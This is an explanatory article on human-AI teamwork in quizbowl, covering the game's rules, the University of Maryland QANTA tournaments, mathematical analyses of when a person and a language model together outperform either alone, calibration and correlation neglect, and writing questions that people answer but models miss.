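# Human-AI complementarity in question answering under time pressure and risk

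## How the quiz game works and why researchers use it

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI model together score higher than either does alone. Researchers look for it in quizbowl, a trivia game that grew out of an American radio and television show of the 1950s. A moderator reads a question to two teams, and any player may interrupt as soon as they trust their answer. Teams lose points for some wrong answers. Since 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland have run tournaments in which people play on the same team as language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots.

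### One question, clue by clue

The tossup, the question that players may interrupt, is a paragraph of clues that all point to one answer. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) reprints a practice tossup from National Academic Quiz Tournaments, an American quizbowl organisation. It begins with a book in which an economist describes licensing a small garment workshop as an experiment, which took him nearly a year. Someone who has read the book can answer at this point, but most people cannot. A player who half-remembers the story might think of another economist who works on poverty, such as Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladeshi pioneer of microcredit.

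The second clue is a book on informal economies and its argument that the assets of the poor are "dead capital". More players will know that phrase than will know about the workshop. The third clue is *The Other Path*, a 1986 book that proposed formal property rights as a way to fight terrorism and whose title plays on the name of a militant group in the author's country. Even a player who knows no economics can work out that the group is the Shining Path and the country is Peru. In the last sentence, the moderator names *The Mystery of Capital* and asks for the Peruvian economist who shares his name with a conquistador. The answer is Hernando de Soto, which a player can now get just by remembering the names of sixteenth-century explorers.

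Suppose a player has a name in mind after the first sentence. The player can interrupt by pressing a buzzer, but must then answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a follow-up question worth up to 30 more, before the opponents have heard any easy clues. A wrong answer loses the team 5 points and shuts all its players out of the tossup. The moderator then reads the remaining clues to the opponents, who can wait for the clue about the conquistador and risk nothing by answering. An early error therefore tends to do more damage than the 5-point penalty alone. Waiting is also risky, because an opponent may know about the workshop and buzz first.

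Models make the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) report a tossup from one of the Maryland tournaments that opened by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI player buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ. Its human teammates immediately asked to silence it for the rest of the game.

### The rules

The Maryland competitions largely follow the conventions of the Academic Competition Federation, which runs college tournaments in the United States. Under the rules in ACF (2024), teams of up to four players compete over twenty tossups. Each team gets one buzz per tossup, and the player who buzzes has five seconds to answer without consulting teammates. The 5-point penalty applies only to the first team to answer wrongly, and only if it buzzed before the moderator finished reading. If neither team answers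 correctly, the tossup "goes dead" and play moves on.

The team that answers a tossup correctly receives a bonus, which almost always has three parts worth 10 points each. Teammates may discuss the bonus, normally have five seconds to answer after each part, and lose no points for a wrong answer. A tossup therefore requires one player to commit quickly on partial information, while on a bonus the team has to settle on one answer from several.

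Quizbowl rules differ in ways that change how a sensible player behaves. According to PACE's *Concise Rules of Tossup/Bonus Quizbowl*, many tournaments award 15 or 20 points for an especially early correct answer, and some allow only three seconds to buzz and two to respond. PACE, which organises high school competitions, deducts no points for wrong interruptions. A player who interrupts wrongly still loses the chance to answer again, but players under PACE rules have less reason to hold back than players with the same knowledge under ACF rules. Results about when people or models buzz therefore apply only to the scoring rules they played under.

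Players call the ordering of clues from hard to easy "pyramidal". Without it, an early buzz would show only quick reflexes or a lucky guess. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) explains that writers also try to make every clue, including the first, fit a single answer. The community scorns openings that mislead knowledgeable players into a wrong buzz. If an opening clue fitted three economists equally well, a wrong answer could reflect the writer's mistake, so researchers need well-edited questions to conclude that the player lacked the knowledge or had less of it than they thought.

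### What a player has to judge

Confidence, in this literature, is the probability that a person or model assigns to its own answer being right. Calibration is how closely that probability matches actual accuracy. Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* explains calibration with a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. A model that answers seven questions in ten correctly but assigns 95% confidence to every answer is fairly accurate but badly calibrated. To abstain is to decline to answer. On a tossup, a player can abstain temporarily by waiting for another clue, then answer a second later.

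A team with an AI member must also decide when to rely on the AI's answers, and Gor and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so. Delegation means letting the model answer without seeing its answer first. In the Maryland tournaments, this happens on tossups, where an AI teammate may buzz by itself unless the humans have muted it. Adoption means using a model's answer after seeing it, which happens on bonuses. The humans first agree on their own answer, then see the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and decide what the team will say.

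Humans decide whether to delegate based on what they believe about a model in general or about its record on the topic. When they decide whether to adopt an answer, they can also inspect that answer and notice if its explanation makes no sense. The organisers record the human answer before they reveal the AI answers, so they can see what the advice changed. A team over-relies on the model if it gives up a correct answer for the model's wrong one, and under-relies if it is wrong and fails to take the model's correct answer.

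### Why trivia

Rodriguez and colleagues make the fullest case for quizbowl as a test bed. Their central point is that after every word, the player must decide whether to buzz with their current best guess or wait for one more word. At each step, the player has heard part of the question and knows whether anyone has already buzzed wrongly. The payoff comes at the end and depends on who was first to answer correctly. They model this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices under uncertainty, and compare it to a doctor ordering one test after another until confident of a diagnosis. Both the player and the doctor must weigh the drawbacks of gathering more information against the risk of a wrong conclusion.

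An ordinary question-answering test gives the whole question at once and counts the right answers. Two systems can both score 70% even if one clearly signals which of its answers are doubtful and the other is equally sure of everything. The first is far more useful to a human partner, but the score doesn't reflect this. Rewarding abstention does not by itself solve the problem. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019) give the example of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. A correct abstention adds as much to the overall score as a correct answer, so the score doesn't show whether a system is good at answering or at abstaining.

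The same paper argues that most tests waste questions, because a question that every system gets right or every system gets wrong cannot separate them. In its simulation, 2,500 questions are enough to tell two systems apart if every question discriminates between them. If three quarters are too easy, too hard or faulty, the number rises to 15,000. A tossup avoids much of this waste because it contains hard and easy versions of the same problem. Nearly everyone gets de Soto eventually, so the tossup compares how early they get it.

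The American television quiz *Jeopardy!* looks similar but lacks this property. Players must wait until the host has finished reading, and anyone who presses too soon is locked out for a fraction of a second. When several contestants know the answer, the one with the fastest reflexes gets to respond. This helped Watson, the IBM computer that beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter in 2011, because it received an electronic signal when the buzzers went live, while they watched for a light. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber, in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, cite that match as proof of how efficient competitions are, since the world accepted the verdict after 122 answers. The match is a poor example because the result may have owed something to reaction time.

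Quizbowl also gives researchers participants who are good at the task and want to win. Paid crowdworkers, the usual human baseline, may be neither skilled nor motivated, and Boyd-Graber and Börschinger observe that a system that did better than the average person at brain surgery would not be a superhuman surgeon. Quizbowl players practise for pleasure, which produces data. Rodriguez and colleagues collected 3.9 million records from a website where people play alone or against each other. The average user buzzed after 65% of the question and was right about 60% of the time, so buzzing carries a real risk of error for an ordinary enthusiast, though strong tournament players do much better.

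The person asking a trivia question already knows the answer, which is rarely true of someone consulting a chatbot. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber accept this and distinguish tests of how well a system serves people who need information from tests, such as quizbowl, that probe and compare the abilities of whoever is answering. Success on the second kind of test may not carry over to the first. The artificiality is useful for research on teams, because a fixed right answer lets an observer tell whether a player was correct to trust the model. But it also excludes the many situations in which nobody can tell, even afterwards.

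The case for using quizbowl in research comes largely from its enthusiasts. Jordan Boyd-Graber, the Maryland computer scientist behind much of this work, played from high school through graduate school and is an author of all three papers that make the argument. This is a reason to want evidence from other tasks before treating a quizbowl result as a general fact about people and AI. It doesn't weaken the point about repeated decisions, which follows from the rules of the game.

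### From opponents to teammates

The Maryland group named its project QANTA, for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity", and for years used it to pit machines against people. QANTA debuted in 2015 at a national high school championship, where it tied 200–200. That October it beat Jennings in Seattle, winning the first seven questions, though it missed the last one by answering "natural rubber" when asked for a Dutch physicist. Maryland Today's *What Is … a "Jeopardy!"-worthy Computer* quotes Jennings as saying that QANTA really was faster than he was, whereas Watson's main advantage had been its buzzing.

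The University of Maryland's computer system lost 145–345 to a strong human quiz bowl team in 2016. A redesigned version won 260–215 in Atlanta the next year. The university's *UMD Computerized System Beats Human Quiz Bowl Team at Atlanta Exhibition* (2017) attributes part of the improvement to better optimisation of the component that decides when to buzz.

The organisers also opened the contest to outsiders. A system from the company Studio Ousia lost to a high school team in 2016 and beat an invited human team in 2017. In 2018, according to QANTA's *Competitions*, the group asked writers for questions designed to stump computers. Researchers call such questions adversarial when models fail on them but people can still understand and answer them. Human teams won the tournament at the end of that year.

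In May 2019 four *Jeopardy!* champions, Roger Craig, Aaron Lichtig, Kristin Sausville and Monica Thieu, beat a team of computer systems 190–160. Carroll presents the match as coming near the end of the era in which people could still win. The match is weak evidence for this because the systems were undergraduates' final projects, according to the University of Maryland's *Four Jeopardy! champions competed against CMSC 470 Natural Language Processing Students*, and stronger systems existed at the time. Craig thought his team would have won perhaps 60% of repeated matches.

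Computers have clearly improved relative to human players, though. Carroll reports that on one recent set of quizbowl questions, the AI system was right about 70% of the time and the human players about 55%. Boyd-Graber says that computers now answer more accurately than people who are good at the game. Part of the advantage people still have is in judging how likely their answers are to be right. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) found people less accurate than the models they tested but generally better calibrated.

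If a model outscores strong players, another head-to-head match mostly confirms the ranking. Letting the model answer everything is the best policy for a mixed team only if the people can neither supply answers it lacks nor spot its mistakes. In June 2025 the Maryland group therefore ran a game with up to three people and two AI teammates on each team. The early evidence favours keeping the people. On bonuses, where they had the final say, teams got 81.7% of parts right, against 42.8% for the humans' first answers and 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random.

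QANTA (2026) scheduled an in-person tournament for 27 June and an online one for the following day, with clues that could now include photographs, artworks, maps and scientific figures. People see an image while the moderator reads the accompanying text, but computers receive the image only after the reading ends, to allow for human reaction time (QANTA, *Rules Overview*, 2026). Teams can also now choose how much to delegate to their AI teammates. Under QANTA's *Human Rules* (2026), a team can let them buzz freely, mute them, or have a person decide when to buzz and the computer supply the answer. On bonuses, a correct response now earns fewer points if the team has looked at the AI's answer.

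## When a second answerer can improve on the first

When a team's own answer to a bonus differs from the model's, the team has to choose between them. How much it can gain depends on how often exactly one of the answers is right and how well the team chooses in those cases. The separate accuracies of the team and the model aren't enough to determine either of these quantities.

### Counting who is right

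Suppose a person and a model separately answer 100 bonus parts, with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Person wrong | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Whichever answer the team picks, it scores the 35 parts that both get right and loses the 20 that both get wrong. Its result depends on the other 45, where only one is right. A team that always chose correctly on those would score 80. This ceiling is the share of questions that at least one party gets right alone.

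Always accepting the model's answer gives a score of 70, which is 25 more than the person scores alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a gain of this kind leaves open why a person should be involved at all. To beat the model as well, the team must choose correctly on more than 35 of the 45 parts (78%). A team that chose by tossing a coin would score 57.5 on average, which is worse than always accepting the model's answer.

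In general, let *h* be the share of questions that only the person gets right and *m* the share that only the model gets right. The team beats the better of the two if, in the cases where exactly one is right, it chooses correctly more often than

max(*h*, *m*) / (*h* + *m*).

For two equally accurate parties, this bar is 50%, so choosing between their answers better than chance produces a gain. The bar rises as the model becomes more accurate than the person, by an amount that depends on which questions the model learns to answer. Suppose the model in the table improves from 70 to 75 by learning five of the parts that neither party could answer. The ceiling rises to 85 and the bar to 80%. If the model instead learns five of the ten parts that only the person knew, the ceiling stays at 80 and the bar rises to 87.5%. Both improved models have the same accuracy, but the person can add up to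 10 points to the first and only 5 to the second.

The table also shows why it is hard for a weaker partner to help. The team has 10 chances to correct the model and 35 chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A team that makes six of the ten corrections comes out ahead only if it wrongly overrules the model on fewer than six of the 35.

Separate accuracy scores don't show how much a person and a model could improve on each other. If the person is right on 45% of questions and the model on 70%, both might be right on anywhere from 15% to 45% of them. The share that at least one gets right, which is the ceiling for choosing between their answers, would then range from 100% down to 70%. If their errors were unrelated, the ceiling would be 83.5%. Researchers therefore need to know which questions each got right.

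Quizbowl questions are open-ended, so a team and a model can disagree and both be wrong, which can't happen on a yes-or-no question. This complicates the count, because some disagreements don't include a right answer and the team can't tell which ones. The ceiling also covers only what a team can get by choosing between existing answers, while players who discuss a bonus can arrive at an answer that neither they nor the model had at first.

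### What a second answer is worth

The best possible use of the model's answer sets a limit on how much the model can help. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the value of the model's information as the best expected score with both the person's information and the model's, minus the best expected score with the person's information alone. The best expected score is that of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of signals goes with each right answer.

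In the table, when the two answers differ, the model is right in 35 cases and the person in 10, so an ideal decision-maker who sees only the answers should always follow the model. Seeing the model's answer therefore adds 25 points to the person's result, while the person's answer adds nothing for someone who already has the model's, because it never changes the decision.

The person's answers become valuable if something helps identify the cases where the person is right. Suppose that, among the 45 parts, the person is very sure on 12 and right on 8 of those, but right on only 2 of the other 33. A team that follows the person on the 12 and the model on the rest gains 8 and loses 4, for a score of 74. This team relies on the person's confidence, but it could also use the topic of the question or notice a foolish explanation from the model. The model's confidence may be less useful. In the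 quiz tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that when people and AI disagreed, the model's confidence was near chance at indicating who was right.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) analyses a version of this problem with two kinds of case. A person and a model together can do better than either alone if one's error differs much more between the two kinds of case than the other's. This is possible even when both do worse on the same kind, so a team doesn't need a topic on which the model is generally bad and the person generally good.

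Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the value of information by how much it improves the payoff of a decision. In their example, getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, so the umbrella is worth taking if the chance of rain is above one in three. A forecast that raises someone's estimate from 10% to 30% gives them information about the weather but doesn't improve their payoff, because they still leave the umbrella at home.

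They also show how to estimate the value from records. They train one statistical model to predict the truth from people's decisions alone, and another to predict it from those decisions plus the new signal. The estimated value is the difference between the payoffs of acting on each model's predictions. For a task of spotting faked videos, they calculated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own decisions about 15%. The decisions people made with the AI's help contained about 30%, so people left much of the AI's information unused.

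An accurate model can help a particular person a lot or not at all, depending on where its answers come from. In the Hernando de Soto tossup, the model's training data might include the text of the book about the garment workshop, which the player has never heard of. The model then supplies a fact the player lacks. Or both might have encountered the title *The Other Path*, but only one connects it to Peru. That difference helps the team only if it can tell which interpretation is better. Or both might wrongly answer Muhammad Yunus for the same reason, in which case the model's answer adds nothing, however accurate the model is in general.

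According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Hemmer and colleagues (2025) base complementarity on differences in information and differences in capability, which correspond to holding different facts and reading the same facts differently. The 2026 paper objects that complementarity can be measured only once the right answers are known. A team in the middle of a match therefore can't observe whether it is benefiting.

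### Repeated evidence mistaken for a second opinion

Agreement between two answerers is reassuring only if one could have been wrong without the other. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from one of them raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, because so many patients are healthy that most flags are false alarms. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

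If the AI flags an X-ray only because of the same shadow the doctor saw, its flag adds no information, and the chance that the diagnosis is correct is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flag as an independent second opinion will put that chance at 83%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of when the mistake does damage, for decisions with two possible answers. An MIT press release publicised the theory (WebWire, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, 30 November 2026). In the theory, each party's evidence is a collection of cues. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, and trust is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount.

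An AI can make a player's answers worse by repeating evidence the player already has. Suppose a player has ten equally strong clues, six for the right answer and four against it, and the AI has considered only those four. If the player treats the AI's verdict as new evidence, the player counts those four twice, making it six against eight, and gives up a correct answer. An ideal decision-maker would notice the repetition. In the theory, such a person working with the AI never does worse than either would alone.

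Kong and colleagues prove that when a person ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI can do harm once overlap exceeds 1 minus half the trust, which is one half at full trust. Their formulas can be converted into accuracy for a person who is right 76% of the time alone and trusts the AI fully. At 50% overlap, the team does better than both of its members with any AI up to about 82% accuracy, and beyond that the AI does better alone. At 90% overlap, the team does better than both only if the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 77%.

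Distrusting the AI partly protects someone who ignores how much its evidence overlaps with their own. At 90% overlap, half trust lowers the accuracy at which the AI starts to help from about 74% to 71%. But at 50% overlap, half trust also lowers the accuracy at which the AI alone outperforms the team, from about 82% to 80%. Such a person should therefore discount a weak AI that repeats what they know, but would do worse by discounting a strong one that brings new evidence.

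The press release's claim that a team with this problem will do worse than either member alone doesn't follow from the November theorem. Under that theorem, the team does worse than the person only when the AI is weaker than the person, and worse than the AI only when the AI is stronger, so it can't do worse than both. In the earlier version by Amin and colleagues, where the task is to estimate a number and large errors count heavily, double-counting can make the team worse than both members if their overlap is very high and their skill is similar.

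Kong and colleagues also looked for the effect in ChatBench, a set of records from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers paired with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone, while workers paired with Llama scored about the same as Llama alone.

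The workers mostly trusted the AI too little, and double-counting was not the main reason for the shortfall. At the estimated trust of 0.285, a weak AI can do harm only if overlap exceeds 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored it completely. The workers followed GPT-4o on 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that followed it on 92% would have raised their score to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the model's reasoning and the rule could not.

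Radiology provides better evidence that people neglect overlap. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, who found that two errors explained how radiologists used an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they didn't account for the correlation between the two. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) attributes the low weight more to people's overconfidence in their own judgement than to a lack of confidence in the AI.

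Quiz players seem to make a related mistake. Gor and colleagues report that under-reliance rose to 60.7% when an AI suggestion agreed with the humans' wrong first answer. They call this confirmation bias, but their figures don't show whether the AI had reached the wrong answer from the same clues. In an interview with MIT IDE, Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment, suggests training AI tools on the information that people are not already looking at, so that the tools' advice is independent by design.

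### Combining answers by formula

A team could also use a formula to choose its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built one for image recognition in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. In their study, 145 people and five image classifiers sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the classifiers gave a probability for every category.

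The method assumes that each party has a hidden score for every category and that the right category tends to score higher. The scores also contain random error, which may be correlated between the parties. From pictures with known answers, the method estimates how strong each party is and how far their errors go together. Call the person's strength *H*, the machine's *M* and the correlation *ρ*. If the random errors have equal spread, the strength *S* of the best combination is given by

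*S*² = (*H*² + *M*² − 2*ρHM*) / (1 − *ρ*²).

If a person has a strength of 1 and a machine has a strength of 1.5, their combination has a strength of 1.80 when their errors are uncorrelated. This drops to 1.56 at a correlation of 0.4, and to exactly 1.5 at two thirds, where the person adds nothing. At still higher correlations the combination improves again, because the formula can use the person's scores to estimate the shared error and subtract it. A quiz team choosing between two spoken answers can't make this correction because it has no scores.

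Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between people and machines, against roughly 0.7 between two people or between two machines. Mixed pairs did better than pairs of the same kind only when the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy. This comparison tests whether a machine is a more useful partner than a second person, not whether a pair beats its better member. Their results also support asking people how sure they are. On the most distorted pictures, combining the two answers alone gave the right answer 63.6% of the time, and adding the human confidence ratings raised this to 68.6%.

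In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced this method with a simpler regression. They used it to combine the judgments of neuroscientists and Llama 2 models on a test of predicting study results. Adding the humans, who were less accurate than the models, improved every team of models, but the gain was no longer reliable when the regression ignored confidence. They deliberately avoided the best available models because they thought people may have nothing to add to a vastly superior teammate.

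In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim to derive a single level of error correlation above which teamwork is pointless, but their formula is not usable for accurate answerers. A footnote restricts it to agents who do little better than guessing. For two agents who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives a limit of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Their text gives the limit as 0.8. They also write that nearly perfect agents need almost uncorrelated errors, but the rule they have just stated would allow a correlation close to 1.

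If two agents are each right on 80% of questions and their errors correlate at 0.8, exactly one of them is right on 6.4% of questions. Always choosing the right answer on those questions would raise the team's accuracy to 83.2%. Whether the team gets any of that gain depends on how well it chooses between the two answers, which the correlation alone doesn't determine.

### Why good confidence is not enough

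Choosing the more confident party's answer can fail even if both parties are perfectly calibrated. The following 22 yes-or-no questions show how. In each row, the person is more confident on half the questions and the model on the other half.

| Questions | Right answer | More confident party | Less confident party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | Yes, 100% | Yes, 80% |
| 4 | No | Yes, 80% | No, 67% |
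| 2 | Yes | Yes, 100% | No, 67% |

Answers given with 80% confidence are right 16 times out of 20, and those given with 67% confidence are right 4 times out of 6, so the calibration is exact. The person and the model each get 19 questions right. A team that always follows whichever of them is more confident gets 18 right, because it gets all four questions in the middle row wrong.

This example follows the pattern of a proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider fixed rules that turn calibrated parties' probabilities into an answer to a yes-or-no question. They prove that if a rule never does worse than the *least* accurate party in any possible situation, it must essentially always follow the same party. It may switch only to another party who is completely certain, since a calibrated party who is certain is always right.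 Averaging the probabilities and taking a majority vote therefore also do worse than the least accurate party in some situations.

This happens because calibration describes a party's answers on average. An answer given with 80% confidence may be right far less often when the other party disagrees, as in the middle row of the table. A team with records of both parties' past answers could learn that "no" is correct when one party says "yes" at 80% and the other says "no" at 67%, and it would then get all 22 questions right. Peng and colleagues accordingly say that collaboration works elsewhere because the parties' errors are independent or because there is data on how their answers are related.

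The theorem shows that a given rule isn't guaranteed to work, because it fails in at least one situation. It doesn't show how common such situations are. Peng and colleagues also note that it doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers, which include nearly all quizbowl questions. The theorem gives quiz teams a good reason to practise with a particular model before relying on its confidence, but it doesn't show that they will do worse by working with one.

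Combining predictions can also lose calibration. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the person and the model are each calibrated within their own way of grouping questions. Suppose a player is right on 90% of opera questions and 40% of chemistry questions, and the player's confidence reflects this. A formula that receives only the player's answer can't account for the difference unless the model's output happens to reveal it. Its combined probabilities will tend to be too low on opera and too high on chemistry. The paper proves that, under conditions like these, even the best formula preserves the model's calibration but not the person's.

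A common method updates the model's probabilities according to how often the person confuses one answer with another. It assumes that the person's and the model's answers are independent, given the right answer. If both rely on the same features, the method counts that evidence twice, so the update distorts even perfect probabilities. On the pictures from the Steyvers experiment, the best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combination. In a test on skin lesions, better calibration did improve the combination when the model saw only the image and the simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position.

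Delegation avoids this difficulty because whoever answers keeps their own calibration, but someone or something has to decide who answers. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a rule for making this decision is optimal only if it can identify the questions on which the person is more likely to be right than the model. The better the person is, the more information about them the rule needs, until it has almost enough to replace them. If the person has information that isn't available to the rule, the rule will generally make avoidable mistakes. An automatic rule for sharing out tossups would face this problem, because it can't detect whether a player has just recognised the garment workshop. The player knows, but has to decide whether to mute the model without having seen its answer.

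## Choosing and writing questions on which people and models fail differently

A designer can search the records of past games for questions that only the person or only the model got right. The designer can also pay writers to produce new questions that people can answer but a model gets wrong.

### Finding where strengths differ

In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) looked for differences between people and AI systems in over 300,000 answers to quizbowl questions. Their method, CAIMIRA, estimates several skills for each person or AI system and uses them to predict which questions each will get right.

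The human answers came from 155 players on Protobowl, a practice website. The researchers put the same questions to about 70 AI systems, from search programs that only fetch Wikipedia pages to GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models. They turned each tossup into a series of items, each adding one clue to the one before, which gave 3,042 items in total. The researchers assumed that a player who buzzed correctly after a given clue would also have been right with more clues, and that a player who was wrong would also have been wrong with fewer. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers also pooled players of similar skill into groups of 5, 10 or 15 and took the majority answer.

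The simplest way to analyse such data comes from educational testing. Item response theory, in its basic form, gives each test taker one skill and each question one difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference. A model with more skill than a person then has the better chance on every question, so the theory can't describe a pair with different strengths. CAIMIRA instead uses five skills. Each question has a difficulty *d* for each skill, and a relevance *r*, which is the weight that skill carries on that question. The five weights add up to 1. For someone with skills *s*₁ to *s*₅,

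chance of a right answer = σ(*r*₁(*s*₁ − *d*₁) + … + *r*₅(*s*₅ − *d*₅)).

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

Suppose only two skills matter, knowledge of history and the ability to work out indirect descriptions. A model scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and a human player scores 0 and 2. A question has difficulty 1 for history and 0.5 for description. If history carries 80% of the weight, the model has a 67% chance of answering correctly and the player 38%. If description carries 80%, the model's chance drops to 45% and the player's rises to 73%.

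CAIMIRA estimates relevance and difficulty from the text of the question, its answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page, so it can rate a new question before anyone has answered it. Rating a new AI system requires that system's answers and another round of training. Gor and colleagues chose five skills because adding more barely improved the predictions, and they named the skills afterwards based on what the relevant questions had in common.

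| Skill | Typical question | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Describes a story or character without naming anyone | People, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo |
| History and events | Connects people, places and events | Large language models, often ahead of people |
| Scientific facts | Tests concepts from a scientific field | Both people and large models |
| Cultural records | Asks who wrote, composed or led what | Most participants, since these were fairly easy |
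| Complex semantics | Describes a well-known event in intricate sentences | Search programs, which easily found the right page |

One history question asks for the man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a named castle. If the model has stored the fact, the castle's name leads it almost directly to Richard the Lionheart. A question about an unnamed detective in an unnamed novel has no clue that is as easy to look up.

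The human lead on indirect descriptions is less certain than the table suggests. Gor and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo matched *individual* players on complex questions of this kind, so some of the lead may come from pooling up to 15 people. On the other hand, the quiz questions had been public since 2011, and models trained on them would look more capable than they were.

All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and later results show that topic doesn't reliably predict whether people or models will do better. In the GRACE competitions, Sung and colleagues found that literature was the players' best subject and the worst or second-worst for every model. In the 2025 tournaments, Gor and colleagues listed literature among the subjects where AI excelled. Both the questions and the models had changed, so the two results don't show how much models improved at literature.

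Models' difficulty with indirect clues has lasted longer. One GRACE question described Alice Walker's trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly said Alice Walker. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes similar errors in a system that topped the 2026 QANTA leaderboard. During development, when the system buzzed early, it found the right book but the wrong character, confusing Frodo with Bilbo and Nick Carraway with Jay Gatsby.

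By then, such systems made far fewer errors on complete questions. The finished system answered 89.1% of bonus parts correctly, but only 72.5% of the tossups it buzzed on. It used a smaller model for tossups, so the missing clues don't explain the whole difference. Even so, a designer looking for model errors will probably find more of them partway through a tossup than on a bonus.

### Writing against a model

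Adversarial writing lets writers see where a model fails while they can still change the question. For GRACE, Sung and colleagues hired six experienced quizbowl writers and ten editors. After every sentence, the writing interface showed a guess from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with its confidence and an alert if it would have buzzed. Writers had to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence while keeping the clues pyramidal, meaning ordered from hardest to easiest, for people. The instructions encouraged clues that made the model confident in a wrong answer.

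One question asks for a number that recurs in Chinese literature. It begins by describing a short story whose main character obsessively reads a book with the number in its title. In an early draft, the second sentence was "This number of characters appear in the name of a Chinese classic." The model answered correctly, presumably because the sentence contains nearly all the words in the title of the *Three Character Classic*. The published version instead describes a work that teaches children and opens with the statement that people are born good. This clue no longer contains the words of the title, but someone who learned the text at school can recognise its first line.

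The later clues to the answer, three, get easier. The third refers to a poetry anthology named for one hundred times the number, *Three Hundred Tang Poems*. The fourth describes it as the number of visits a man makes to a hut to recruit the Sleeping Dragon, and the number of characters who swear the Peach Garden Oath. Finally, the moderator asks how many kingdoms are in the title of a novel by Luo Guanzhong.

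The writer then checked every question for errors and ambiguity, as did a subject editor and a head editor. GPT-4 correctly answered 31% of the 243 finished questions after seeing 60% of the clues, compared with 80% on TrickMe, a 2019 set written to be hard for older systems. With all the clues, it still answered only 52% of the new questions correctly. The writers had designed these questions to be hard for the weaker GPT-3.5, so the difficulty carried over to a better model.

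People found the questions hard too. Fifteen players gave a guess after every clue on a sample of 35 to 40 questions, and their accuracy rose faster than the models'. But for most of each question, only the top quarter of these players were more accurate than the best models, so a question written to favour people may favour only experts.

A question can also defeat a model because it is badly written. QANTA's *What's a Pyramidal Adversarial Question* tells writers to avoid questions with several defensible answers, false assumptions, or words such as "greatest" with no stated criterion. It also warns against asking where something is without saying whether the answer should be a city or a country. It suggests checking whether a strong player could explain why each clue points to the answer.

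Success rates alone won't reveal flaws such as ambiguity. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, compare "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, with "Who founded Tbilisi?" The two might have the same success rate, but only the second becomes easier with more knowledge. GRACE's editors may also have missed some ambiguities. Models were especially overconfident on a question about fish as a Buddhist symbol, and Sung and colleagues note that other animals have symbolic meanings in Buddhism too.

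### Themed packets and image clues

The Maryland organisers gave each game in the 2025 tournaments a packet of questions on one theme, aimed at a known weakness of AI or of people. Themes included music, spatial reasoning, cultural references and wordplay. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* ranks the music and spatial reasoning packets among the three most adversarial.

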